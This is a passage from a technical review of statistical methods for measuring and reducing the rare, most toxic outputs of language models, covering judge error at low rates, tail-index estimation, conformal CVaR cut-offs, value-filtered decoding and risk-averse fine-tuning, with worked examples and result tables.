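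A change in steering also requires a new forecast, because steering can alter the slope of the line as well as its height. Suppose the table above shows the worst prompt's risk under steering setting A. Under setting B, the worst of 100 prompts has a risk of 0.15% and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 0.2%. B looks more dangerous in a test of either size, but extending the lines to 100,000 prompts gives a risk of 0.3% for B and 2.1% for A. Wider use alone can therefore reverse which setting is riskier, even if neither model changes.

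Jones and colleagues faced a similar ranking problem when they used forecasts to predict which of two models for writing attack prompts would find the riskier prompt for the same cost. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. If forecasts of steering settings are about as accurate, they could identify large differences in worst-case risk but not small ones.

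### Judge errors at low rates

All these methods rely on a scorer, and at very low rates its false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as happened among the high-scoring texts after Welbl and colleagues' strongest detoxification. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

sθ + f(1 − θ)

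*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a judge with s = 90% and f = 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 90% too high, and about half of the flagged items are false alarms. The same judge gives the following results at other rates:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% |
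| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 99% |

If steering doubled the true rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, the measured rate would rise by only 8%. Detecting this rise with 80% power would take about 2.2 million outputs per condition, instead of 235,000 with a perfect judge. False alarms can also raise the measured rate when the true rate hasn't changed. If steering made the model discuss harmful topics more fully when refusing, the false-alarm rate f might rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would nearly double the measured rate.

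If s and f are known, a researcher can correct the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in the notation used here is

θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With a measured rate of 0.15% and the same judge, the corrected rate is about 0.06%. But f, the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags, has to be estimated from outputs that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags one of 1,000 harmless outputs, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.16% down to a negative number, which in practice means zero. To show that f is below one in 100,000, the judge would have to flag none of about 300,000 outputs that people had labelled harmless.

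Importance sampling leaves this bias in place and makes it more erratic. In the idealised example, a harmful response from the proposal has a weight of 0.0005, while a refusal has a weight of about 1.25, because the original model refuses more often than the proposal. One refusal flagged by mistake would add 1.25 / 500 = 0.25% to the estimate, 25 times the true risk of 0.01%. With f = 0.1%, there is a 33% chance of at least one such mistake among the roughly 400 refusals. Such mistakes are easy to find, because a person could read the hundred or so flagged responses, starting with those that have the largest weights.

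Reading flagged responses doesn't reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judge models for agents that carry out transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. That zero rate places no limit on the true rate unless people check the conversations independently. If the judge's sensitivity, s, were known to be 20%, zero flags in n outputs would give an upper bound of about 15/n instead of 3/n. If s is unknown, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Finding no harmful output in a sample of 1,000 shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged outputs are harmful.

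## Whether the shape of the tail adds information

The exceedance rate measures how many outputs score above a threshold, and CVaR measures the average score in the upper tail. Two tails can match on both measures and still differ in shape, with scores that thin out soon after the threshold in one and extend much further in the other. Measuring shape takes more data, so it is only worthwhile if it distinguishes models that the mean and CVaR don't.

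### Ranking models by their worst outputs

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues argue in *Risk Assessment and Statistical Significance in the Age of Foundation Models* (2023, published in 2024 as *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*) that a model's rank should reflect its worst outputs as well as its typical ones. Their preferred test uses second-order stochastic dominance, which compares the average score of the worst share p of outputs for every p from 0 to 1. That average is CVaR, and at p = 1 it is the mean. A model that dominates another therefore has a mean and CVaRs at least as good as the other's. If the mean and CVaR rank two models in opposite orders, neither dominates.

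Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far two models depart from it. Let C(p) be the average score of the worst share p, multiplied by p. The violation ratio for the claim that A dominates B is then

∫ [C_A(p) − C_B(p)]² dp over the shares where A is worse / ∫ [C_A(p) − C_B(p)]² dp over all shares

A ratio of 0 means that A dominates B, and a ratio of 1 means that B dominates A. In some of their tests, A counts as better if the ratio is below a tolerance of 0.08, 0.25 or 0.4. Another test uses no tolerance and ranks each model by its average ratio against all the others.

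Even the strictest tolerance can miss a serious change in the tail. In constructed case 1, steering halved the score of ordinary outputs but doubled the frequency of severe outputs from 1% to 2%. CVaR is higher after steering for every share between 1% and 18%, yet the violation ratio for the claim that the steered model dominates is only 0.008. The severe outputs have little effect on the ratio because they add at most 0.008 to the difference in C(p), while the milder ordinary outputs eventually make a difference of 0.041 in the other direction.

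For their toxicity experiment, Nitsure and colleagues drew ten completions per prompt from five open models and converted each Perspective score s to −log s, so that higher values meant less toxic text. They highlight two cases, both from non-toxic prompts, in which a rule based on the mean and standard deviation disagreed with one based on the mean and CVaR. Rank 1 is the least toxic.

| Attribute and text scored | Rule | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
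|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack, completion only | Mean and standard deviation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Identity attack, completion only | Mean and CVaR | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Threat, prompt and completion | Mean and standard deviation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Threat, prompt and completion | Mean and CVaR | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Only neighbouring models changed places in the ranking. The paper also gives no toxicity ranking by the mean alone, so the changes may be due to the standard deviation, which penalises unusually harmless outputs as well as toxic ones. Suppose every output of model X has a toxicity score of 0.37, while model Y scores 0.37 on 90% of its outputs and 0.00002 on the rest. Y is never more toxic than X. But if each score is converted to its negative natural logarithm, the mean minus the standard deviation is about 1 for X and −1 for Y, so X would rank as the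 safer model.

The rankings differed much more in a test of how well 12 models followed instructions. Flan-T5, a Google model, ranked fifth or sixth by mean win rate (how often a model beats its rivals) but last by second-order dominance. First-order dominance, which gives no extra weight to the tail, ranked it eighth or eleventh, so only part of the drop comes from the emphasis on bad outputs.

On toxicity, the first-order and second-order tests mostly agreed. The choice of text to score often affected the rankings more than the choice of test. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when Perspective scored only the completions and first when it scored the prompts too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a tail-aware ranking of toxicity would change which model a developer picks.

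### Peaks over threshold and the tail index

CVaR averages the tail into one number. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou asks whether two models can match in both mean and CVaR and still have differently shaped tails. The standard method for measuring shape is called peaks over threshold. A researcher picks a high threshold u, discards every score below it, and records the excess S − u for the rest. For a large class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

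P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y / σ). According to *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011), the tail has a finite end when ξ is negative, decays exponentially when ξ is zero, and is heavy when ξ is positive.

The average excess is σ / (1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, so tails with different indexes can have the same CVaR. All three tails in the table below have an average excess of 1, so if 5% of outputs exceed the threshold in each case, the CVaR of the worst 5% is the same.

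| Tail index | Excess above 1 | Excess above 3 | Excess above 5 | Excess above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 40% | 3.1% | 0.013% | 0 |
| 0 | 37% | 5.0% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The tail with an index of 0.5 has the fewest excesses above 1 but by far the most above 10. With enough data, a researcher could count the outputs at each level, so the index is mainly useful for extrapolating to levels that the sample doesn't reach, much as Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in an evaluation set.

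The threshold has to be high enough for the formula to apply and low enough to leave sufficient data. *ExGAN* (2020), a paper on generating extreme samples, puts the usual choice at around the 95th percentile. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models* describes another common rule of taking the lowest threshold above which the estimates stabilize.

### Zhou's protocol

Zhou compared four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each wrote one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p at 0.9. Detoxify scored the completions without the prompts. A pair of models had to pass five checks, which Zhou calls gates:

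- The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean logits lies entirely within ±0.10.
- The interval for the difference in the CVaR of the worst 10%, also in logits, lies entirely within ±0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 outputs above the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test, the Anderson–Darling test, does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
- Neither tail index changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

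For a pair that passed all five gates, the difference in shape counted as real only if the two tail indexes differed by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals did not overlap. Zhou reports fixing the rules before the main runs, but the analysis moved from raw scores to logits only later.

The first two gates require positive evidence that the models match. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test misses most differences. The tolerance of 0.10 on the logit scale corresponds to a typical score changing from 0.003 to 0.0033.

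Tail indexes need a lot of data because only the outputs above the threshold count. With n such outputs, the standard error of the estimated index is about (1 + ξ) / √n. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of Δ between two models with indexes near zero, a standard test at the 5% level needs

n = 15.7 / Δ²

outputs above the threshold for each model. A gap of 0.10 requires 1,570 of them, or about 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile. Halving the gap to 0.05 quadruples the requirement to about 126,000 prompts.

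### A gap that vanished with more prompts

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. The estimated tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, while the mean score fell from 0.0027 to 0.0022 and the CVaR of the worst 10% fell from 0.021 to 0.016. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the noise made the outputs less toxic by both the mean and CVaR but gave the tail a heavier shape.

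However, each version of the model had only 100 outputs above the threshold, so the standard error of the gap was about 0.26 by the formula above. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the indexes were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009. The goodness-of-fit test had not detected a poor fit in the pilot, presumably because 100 points are too few to reveal one.

The gap of 0.009 isn't reliable either, because it comes from raw scores, which are unsuitable for this method. On the logit scale, the gap was 0.079 with the threshold at the 97th percentile and 0.036 at the 98th. The confidence intervals overlapped at both thresholds.

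### Scores that pile up near 1

With raw Detoxify scores and 30,000 prompts, all four models seemed to have extremely heavy tails. Zhou then converted the scores to logits, and the tail-shape estimates fell to around zero or below.

| Model | Index of raw scores, 95th percentile | Index of logits, 99th percentile | 95% interval for logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
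| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.055 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.099 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.179 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

Mistral-Nemo's raw index of 1.21 cannot describe the whole tail. *On the statistical properties of viral misinformation in online social media* (2016) gives the rule that a generalised Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if its index is below 1, and scores that stop at 1 must have a finite mean. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the raw fit for every model except Qwen. When Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's raw index dropped to −1.01, which corresponds to scores spread evenly up to a hard limit. The outputs above that threshold were clustered near the top of the scale, with 14% scoring more than 0.9.

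Zhou attributes the heavy readings to this upper limit as well. The conversion from logits to scores probably also contributes. A small score is roughly e raised to the power of its logit, so if the logits thin out exponentially with a scale of 1, small scores follow a power law with a tail index of 1. The same outputs can have a light tail as logits and a heavy one as scores, so a tail index is meaningful only when readers know whether it was estimated from logits or scores.

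Using logits removes the upper limit but doesn't turn the scores into a measure of severity. The three completions that Detoxify scored almost identically near 1 have logits of 5.3 (a sports fan's rant), 5.4 (a fictional murder threat) and 6.1 (a quoted argument full of swearing). The quoted argument now looks clearly more extreme than the murder threat, although nothing suggests it would do more harm.

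Even after the conversion, all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test only at the 99th percentile, where each had about 300 outputs left instead of 1,500. The test is easier to pass with less data, as the pilot had already shown.

### A positive result at one threshold

After switching to logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One of these 30 comparisons looked positive. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates, and their tail indexes differed by 0.139, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Someone who had tested only that threshold could have published the difference as a finding.

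Zhou rejects the result under the fifth gate because Qwen's index changed by more than 0.05 at both the 95th and the 99th percentile. This is only partly convincing, because Qwen's index was 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th, a change of 0.012. The rejection therefore has to rest on the 95th percentile. Zhou also cites the wide variation in Qwen's estimates across a range of thresholds, but the range starts at the 70th percentile, where the tail formula may not yet apply.

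The better reason for caution is that the researcher had 30 chances to find a difference. At the 99th percentile, the gap between the same two models was 0.095 and the intervals overlapped.

### How much the negative result rules out

No pair of models met all the requirements at any threshold, and Zhou concludes that the tail index added no information beyond the mean and CVaR. At the 99th percentile, which Zhou uses for the final verdict, only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were comparable in both mean and CVaR. The three pairs that included Mistral-Nemo were far from comparable on either measure, because its mean and CVaR were 2.3 to 2.8 times those of the other models. Mistral-Nemo also had the lowest tail index on the logit scale, so ranking the models by shape alone would have put the most toxic one first.

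The remaining two pairs, Llama-3.2-3B with each of the other small models, had equivalent means but failed the CVaR gate. The estimated differences in CVaR were small, but the confidence intervals extended beyond ±0.20, so the failure does not show that their tails differ. The models in each pair may well have equal CVaRs, but the test was too small to confirm it.

The rule for declaring a difference was also strict. In simulations with known tail indexes, it detected a true gap of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, even with large samples. With 1,500 outputs above the threshold, it detected a gap of 0.15 about 90% of the time.

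The final comparison was much weaker than those figures suggest, because it had only about 300 outputs above the threshold per model, short of the protocol's minimum of 500. By the standard error formula, the two confidence intervals would separate only if the estimated gap were at least about 0.23. A true gap of 0.10 would produce an estimate that large about 6% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that shape matters for these models, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

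With the tolerances for mean and CVaR doubled, three pairs were comparable and still none passed. Zhou also tried a second scorer, which measured how improbable another model found each completion. The generalised Pareto distribution did not fit for any model, and the high-scoring examples were website code and boilerplate, so this test provides little evidence about toxicity.

Even a precise tail index might have limited use with a classifier like Detoxify. Extrapolating from a logit of 6 to a logit of 9 raises the score from 0.998 to 0.9999, and both scores mean only that the classifier is nearly certain. The index seems more promising for harms measured on a scale with no upper limit, such as money lost.

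### Choosing a tail level that matches the harm

The pilot also shows that a tail measure can fail to isolate rare toxic outputs. Without added noise, Qwen's mean score was 0.0027 and its worst tenth averaged 0.021 (the CVaR), far below the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5. By Markov's inequality, at most about 4% of that worst tenth can have scored above 0.5, so this CVaR is an average over mostly mild text.

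CVaR at this level also adds little information beyond the mean. The worst tenth of outputs contributed 0.1 × 0.021 = 0.0021 to the mean of 0.0027, or about three quarters of it. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the chosen tail includes every outcome worse than the best possible one, so CVaR moves exactly with the mean. For example, if a judge model gave 95% of outputs a score of zero, the CVaR of the worst 10% would be ten times the mean, whatever the other 5% scored.

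Zhou's second gate has the same weakness. Suppose a model's 90th percentile toxicity score is 0.003, and its severe outputs, which score 0.90, double from 0.2% to 0.4%. The CVaR of the worst 10% rises by about 0.16 logits, within the 0.20 tolerance. The protocol could treat two models as equivalent even though one produced severe text twice as often.

The mean gives a quick upper limit on which tail levels can describe toxic text. The CVaR of the worst share a cannot exceed the mean divided by a, so for CVaR to reach 0.5 with a mean of 0.0027, the share can be at most 0.54%. Smaller shares leave fewer outputs to average:

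| Share of worst outputs | Highest possible CVaR with a mean of 0.0027 | Outputs averaged in a test of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.027 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 0.54 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 30 |

The right share of outputs to treat as the tail also depends on the model and can change with steering. In Makarov's test, 15.5% of the unsteered Gemma's outputs scored 0.5 or more, so its worst tenth was all toxic. With the selective map, only 0.9% did, and the worst tenth was mostly mild. An exceedance rate avoids this problem because its threshold stays fixed however many outputs exceed it.

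Researchers can also report several quantiles, so that readers can see where in the distribution a change occurred. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) gives seven, from the 10th to the 99th percentile, along with the share of 700 harmful prompts whose responses a classifier scored above 0.4 for harm. With 700 prompts, however, the 99th percentile depends on only about seven responses.

A small test is inadequate for much rarer harms, whatever level is chosen. A deliberate search for failures can find extreme outputs but, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, doesn't show how common they are.

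## Methods that limit the tail directly

Some methods for reducing a model's worst outputs directly target the rate of unsafe outputs or a tail measure, which describes how bad the worst outputs are. They either reject text at generation time or train the model on its worst outputs. Their drawbacks include extra sampling, more refusals or less fluent text, and researchers often don't report how mean toxicity changed.

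### Choosing a cut-off from human ratings

Conformal tail risk control, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats human ratings as the true measure of toxicity. People can't rate every output of a running service, so the program filters outputs with an automatic scorer. The task is to find a cut-off on the automatic score that keeps the CVaR of the human ratings below a target. The program does this with a set of calibration prompts:

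1. For each prompt, the model writes several candidate responses, and people rate all of them.
2. For each possible cut-off, the program keeps the candidates with an automatic score below it.
3. The program records the worst human rating among the kept candidates. If none is left, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero.
4. It computes the CVaR of these worst ratings over all prompts and adds a margin for sampling error, which gives an upper confidence bound.
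5. It chooses the largest cut-off for which this bound, and the bound for every smaller cut-off, does not exceed the target.

Suppose one prompt has these four candidates:

| Candidate | Automatic score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A cut-off of 0.08 keeps only A, so the worst rating is 0.02. A cut-off of 0.2 also keeps B, and the worst rating rises to 0.40. It is still 0.40 at a cut-off of 0.5 and reaches 0.80 at 0.7. The scorer ranks B and C in the wrong order, but a higher cut-off can only add candidates, so the worst rating never falls as the cut-off rises. The search therefore works even with an inaccurate scorer.

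The margin in step 4, for 95% confidence, is

1.645 × s / (a × √n)

where a is the share of worst prompts that CVaR averages and n is the number of prompts. To get s, the program raises every rating below the quantile at 1 − a to that quantile and takes the standard deviation. If s is 0.07 and a is 10%, the margin is 0.015 with 6,000 prompts and 0.047 with 600. A target of 0.25 then requires a measured CVaR of at most 0.235 or 0.203.

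After calibration, the program samples responses to each new prompt until one scores below the cut-off. The expected number of draws for a prompt is 1 divided by the probability that a response passes, so a few difficult prompts can account for most of the draws. If every response passes on 90% of prompts but one in 100 passes on the rest, the average is 10.9 draws per prompt, although 90% of first attempts succeed.

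### What the guarantee covers

If the new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, the true CVaR stays at or below the target with about 95% probability. The remaining 5% is the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a cut-off that is too high. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model or the scorer's accuracy, although with a poor scorer the program has to reject more harmless responses to exclude the toxic ones. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of prompts, such as a jailbreak that appears after release.

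Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as valid for finite samples, but their theorem for the recommended version is asymptotic, so the 95% guarantee holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. They also tested two bounds that are valid for any number of prompts, but both were stricter and needed more draws. One, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, allows for a fixed share of prompts having the highest possible rating. With 6,000 prompts, that share is 1.75%, or 17.5% of the worst tenth. If the highest rating is 1, this bound on the CVaR of the worst 10% can't go below 0.175, even when every measured rating is zero.

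Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model meets any target if it refuses every prompt. A low CVaR is therefore informative only alongside the share of prompts that the model refused. If none of the original candidates passes, a program can avoid refusing by sampling until a response does, but the theorem's guarantee covers only responses chosen from the original candidates.

Severe outputs can still occur when the target is met. If the CVaR of the worst 10% is 0.25, up to 5% of outputs could score 0.5, or up to 2.8% could score 0.9. If the target is a CVaR of 0.15 for the worst half, up to 15% could score 0.5. A developer worried about one severe output in 1,000 would have to control the CVaR of a much smaller share of outputs, which would require a far larger margin for sampling error.

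### The test on Llama 2

Chen and colleagues tested the method with 40 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. They used scores from the original Detoxify classifier in place of human ratings, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased samples as the automatic scorer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the retrained version.

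The targets for the CVaR of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. The measured CVaR stayed within the target in every setting, and the recommended version came closest to it. Less sampling was needed when the scorers agreed more closely. These results are good evidence that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how well it handles real human disagreement or mistakes that both versions of Detoxify share.

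Chen and colleagues report CVaR, value at risk and how much sampling is needed, but not the mean. If the CVaR of the worst 10% is 0.25, the mean could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.25. The mean probably fell too, because the filter removes responses that tend to be toxic, but a stricter cut-off doesn't guarantee a lower mean. In the example with four candidates, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 removes C, which people rated as fairly harmless. The worst rating stays at 0.40, but the average rating of the kept candidates rises from 0.17 to 0.21.

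### Adjusting the cut-off when the tail thickens

A fixed cut-off may become too lax if users start sending more provocative prompts. In a later paper, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust the cut-off after every response. This is harder for CVaR than for the mean, because one new score can change which outputs belong to the worst share. They use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

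CVaR = the minimum over c of [c + (1 / a) × average of max(S − c, 0)]

S is the toxicity score of an output, and a is the share of outputs counted as worst. For the ten scores in the first section, the CVaR of the worst 20% was 0.725. With c = 0.20, the formula gives 0.20 + 5 × (0.35 + 0.70) / 10, which is the same value. With c = 0.10 it gives 0.785, so a poor choice of c overstates CVaR. Once c is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average, so the program can update it one output at a time.

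After each response, the program computes L = c + max(S − c, 0) / a and sets

new cut-off = old cut-off − γ × (L − target)

where γ controls the size of each step. It also moves c towards the value that would have minimised the formula over all past outputs.

Suppose the target is 0.1 for the worst 15%, γ is 0.05 and c is currently 0.05. A response that scores zero raises the cut-off by 0.0025. A response that scores 0.5 lowers it by 0.1475, which cancels the effect of 59 harmless responses. If toxic responses become more common, the cut-off quickly becomes stricter.

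Chen and colleagues prove that the CVaR of all outputs so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of outputs. This holds for any sequence of prompts, even one that an attacker chooses. However, the constant is large. With the settings above, their proof allows a CVaR of almost 0.3 after 10,000 outputs, and the permitted excess falls below 0.02 only after more than half a million. Actual performance can be much better than this worst case.

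The guarantee also covers the whole history, so a long safe period can offset a recent burst of toxicity. If 150 of the last 1,000 outputs score 1 and the other 9,850 outputs score 0, the CVaR of the worst 15% is 0.1 over all 10,000 outputs but 1 over the last 1,000. The program would tighten the cut-off during such a burst, but users would already have received the toxic outputs.

### A semi-synthetic test of the adaptive cut-off

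To simulate a thickening tail, Chen and colleagues ranked several responses from Llama 3.2-3B to each prompt by automatic toxicity score, then selected one at random, making more toxic responses increasingly likely over time. Under their most extreme setting, the selected response came from the most toxic tenth about 41% of the time, compared with 10% under uniform selection. Both the change over time and the ratings were artificial, with Detoxify again used in place of human raters.

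With a target of 0.1 for the worst 15%, the measured CVaR settled near the target under uniform selection, gradual thickening and sudden jumps. It fluctuated more in the two changing conditions, where the cut-off fell substantially over time. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used their 2025 method to choose a fixed cut-off from the first 1,000 samples. This cut-off was so strict that CVaR stayed well below the target. The experiment therefore shows that adapting the cut-off avoids unnecessary strictness, but it does not show that adapting prevents harm a fixed cut-off would have allowed.

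When the filter rejected every candidate in this test, the model gave no response, which counted as zero toxicity. A stricter cut-off could therefore lower the mean but never raise it. Chen and colleagues report how CVaR and the cut-off changed, but not the mean or the refusal rate, so we can't tell how much of the control came from refusing more often. The method also needs a trusted rating of each accepted response before its next update, which is easy to get from Detoxify but expensive to get from human raters.

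### Filtering tokens without disturbing safe responses

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens, so it doesn't have to discard a whole response when only the last few words are toxic, as a filter on finished responses does. A small classifier trained on the model's hidden states predicts the probability that a partial response will end safely, called its value. During generation, the program draws a token and accepts it if the value is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again, up to a fixed number of times. If every draw fails, it takes the token with the highest value.

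This is a form of conditional steering, since the program leaves the text alone as long as the value stays high. It also differs from methods that only make unsafe tokens less likely. Controlled decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues tested for comparison, multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the value and λ sets the strength. With λ = 2, a token with a value of 0 and a probability of 0.1% still has a probability of about 0.014% if the alternatives have values near 1, whereas the value filter removes it completely.

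Einbinder and colleagues prove that with exact values the filter cannot increase the query risk of any prompt, a guarantee that activation steering lacks. Exact values would also make every finished response safe for any c above zero, because an unsafe response has a value of zero by its last token. In practice the classifier makes mistakes, and the program sometimes has to use a token that failed the test.

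Their second result limits how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. If u is the share of the unsteered model's outputs that are unsafe, the bound simplifies to

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [u / (1 − u)]

With u = 1%, the limit is about 1% for c = 0.5 and 9% for c = 0.9. This bound also requires exact values. With a trained classifier, Einbinder and colleagues instead use a collection of safe responses to set c so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of them.

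In one of their tests, they compared the two methods on three sets of prompts. A judge model decided whether each response was safe.

| Prompt set | Unsafe without steering | Unsafe with controlled decoding | Unsafe with value filter | Target for safe responses disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 11.5% | 7.5% | 65% |

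The value filter gave the lowest rate of unsafe responses on every set, but its settings allowed it to disturb 45% to 85% of safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues report that the share of safe responses it actually disturbed was close to the chosen target. A disturbed response can still be safe and helpful, and in a separate comparison they found no significant loss of quality on safe outputs. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the mildest setting in their main comparison, so a stronger setting might have brought its unsafe rate closer to the filter's.

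The tests also provide little evidence about the upper tail. The judge gave only yes/no labels, so the mean is just the share of responses labelled harmful, and a mild insult counts as much as a threat. The standard errors suggest about 200 responses per test, far too few to measure rare harms. The same judge model also labelled the classifier's training data, so the tests could not reveal harmful text that the judge consistently misses.

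### Training on the worst responses

Training, though distinct from steering, can target the same tail measures without extra sampling at generation time. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and training raises the average reward while penalising large departures from the starting model. A good response to one prompt can therefore offset a toxic response to another in that average.

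In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) change which responses the model learns from. Training starts with whole batches, so that the model sees enough good responses, and then gradually discards the responses with the highest rewards. With a risk level of 0.4, the model eventually trains on only the 40 lowest-reward responses in every batch of 100.

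GPT-2 was trained to continue IMDB film reviews positively, and to continue comments from Jigsaw and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts without toxicity. The table shows average scores for the continuations of the riskiest prompts. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | IMDB, sentiment | Jigsaw, non-toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
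| Supervised only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training gave the best result on all three tasks. If the toxicity scores are logits, as their range suggests, it lowered the odds of toxicity by about 30% on Jigsaw and 24% on RealToxicityPrompts compared with ordinary RLHF. The sentiment result is less certain because it varied widely between three training runs. On IMDB, perplexity was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF, a slight loss in language quality.

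A smaller test with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gave a similar result. The sentiment score on the riskiest IMDB prompts was −1.11 with risk-averse training and −1.51 with ordinary RLHF. Perplexity was higher with risk-averse training, at 23.0 compared with 22.1. This was a single run on 70% of the training data, and Chaudhary and colleagues did not report a toxicity test for GPT-J.

The "tail" in these results consists of low-scoring prompts, not low-scoring outputs. For both toxicity tasks, it includes every prompt scoring 5 or less. If that score is also a logit, the tail includes every prompt with a toxicity probability above about 0.7%, which could be a large part of the test. The table therefore shows that continuations of risky prompts became less toxic on average, but not what happened to the most toxic continuations.

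### Does training on the tail also improve the average?

Chaudhary and colleagues claim that their risk-averse training performs better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. Their evidence is two quantile plots for GPT-2, one for IMDB and one for Jigsaw, which order the prompts from riskiest to safest and show the average reward of the continuations at each point. The curve for risk-averse training is higher throughout, with the largest gains among the riskiest prompts. Its overall mean must therefore be higher too, so the plots support the claim for these two tasks. But rare toxic outputs could still have become more common, because averaging the continuations for each prompt can hide them.

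This result is surprising because ordinary RLHF directly maximises the average. If both methods reached the best possible model for their own objectives, risk-averse training could not give a higher average reward after the penalty for departing from the starting model. Ordinary RLHF may have stopped short of its best result, or risk-averse training may have moved the model further from its starting point, which would fit the higher perplexity. Giving ordinary RLHF more training or a weaker penalty would help test these explanations.

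In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison. They used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate copies of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, at five risk levels. Training at level 0.1 concentrates on the worst 10% of responses, while training at 0.9 is close to ordinary training on the average. They then measured CVaR over different shares of outputs. The table gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better, and the probability of positive sentiment on IMDB, where higher is better.

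| Risk level in training | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.174 | 0.083 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
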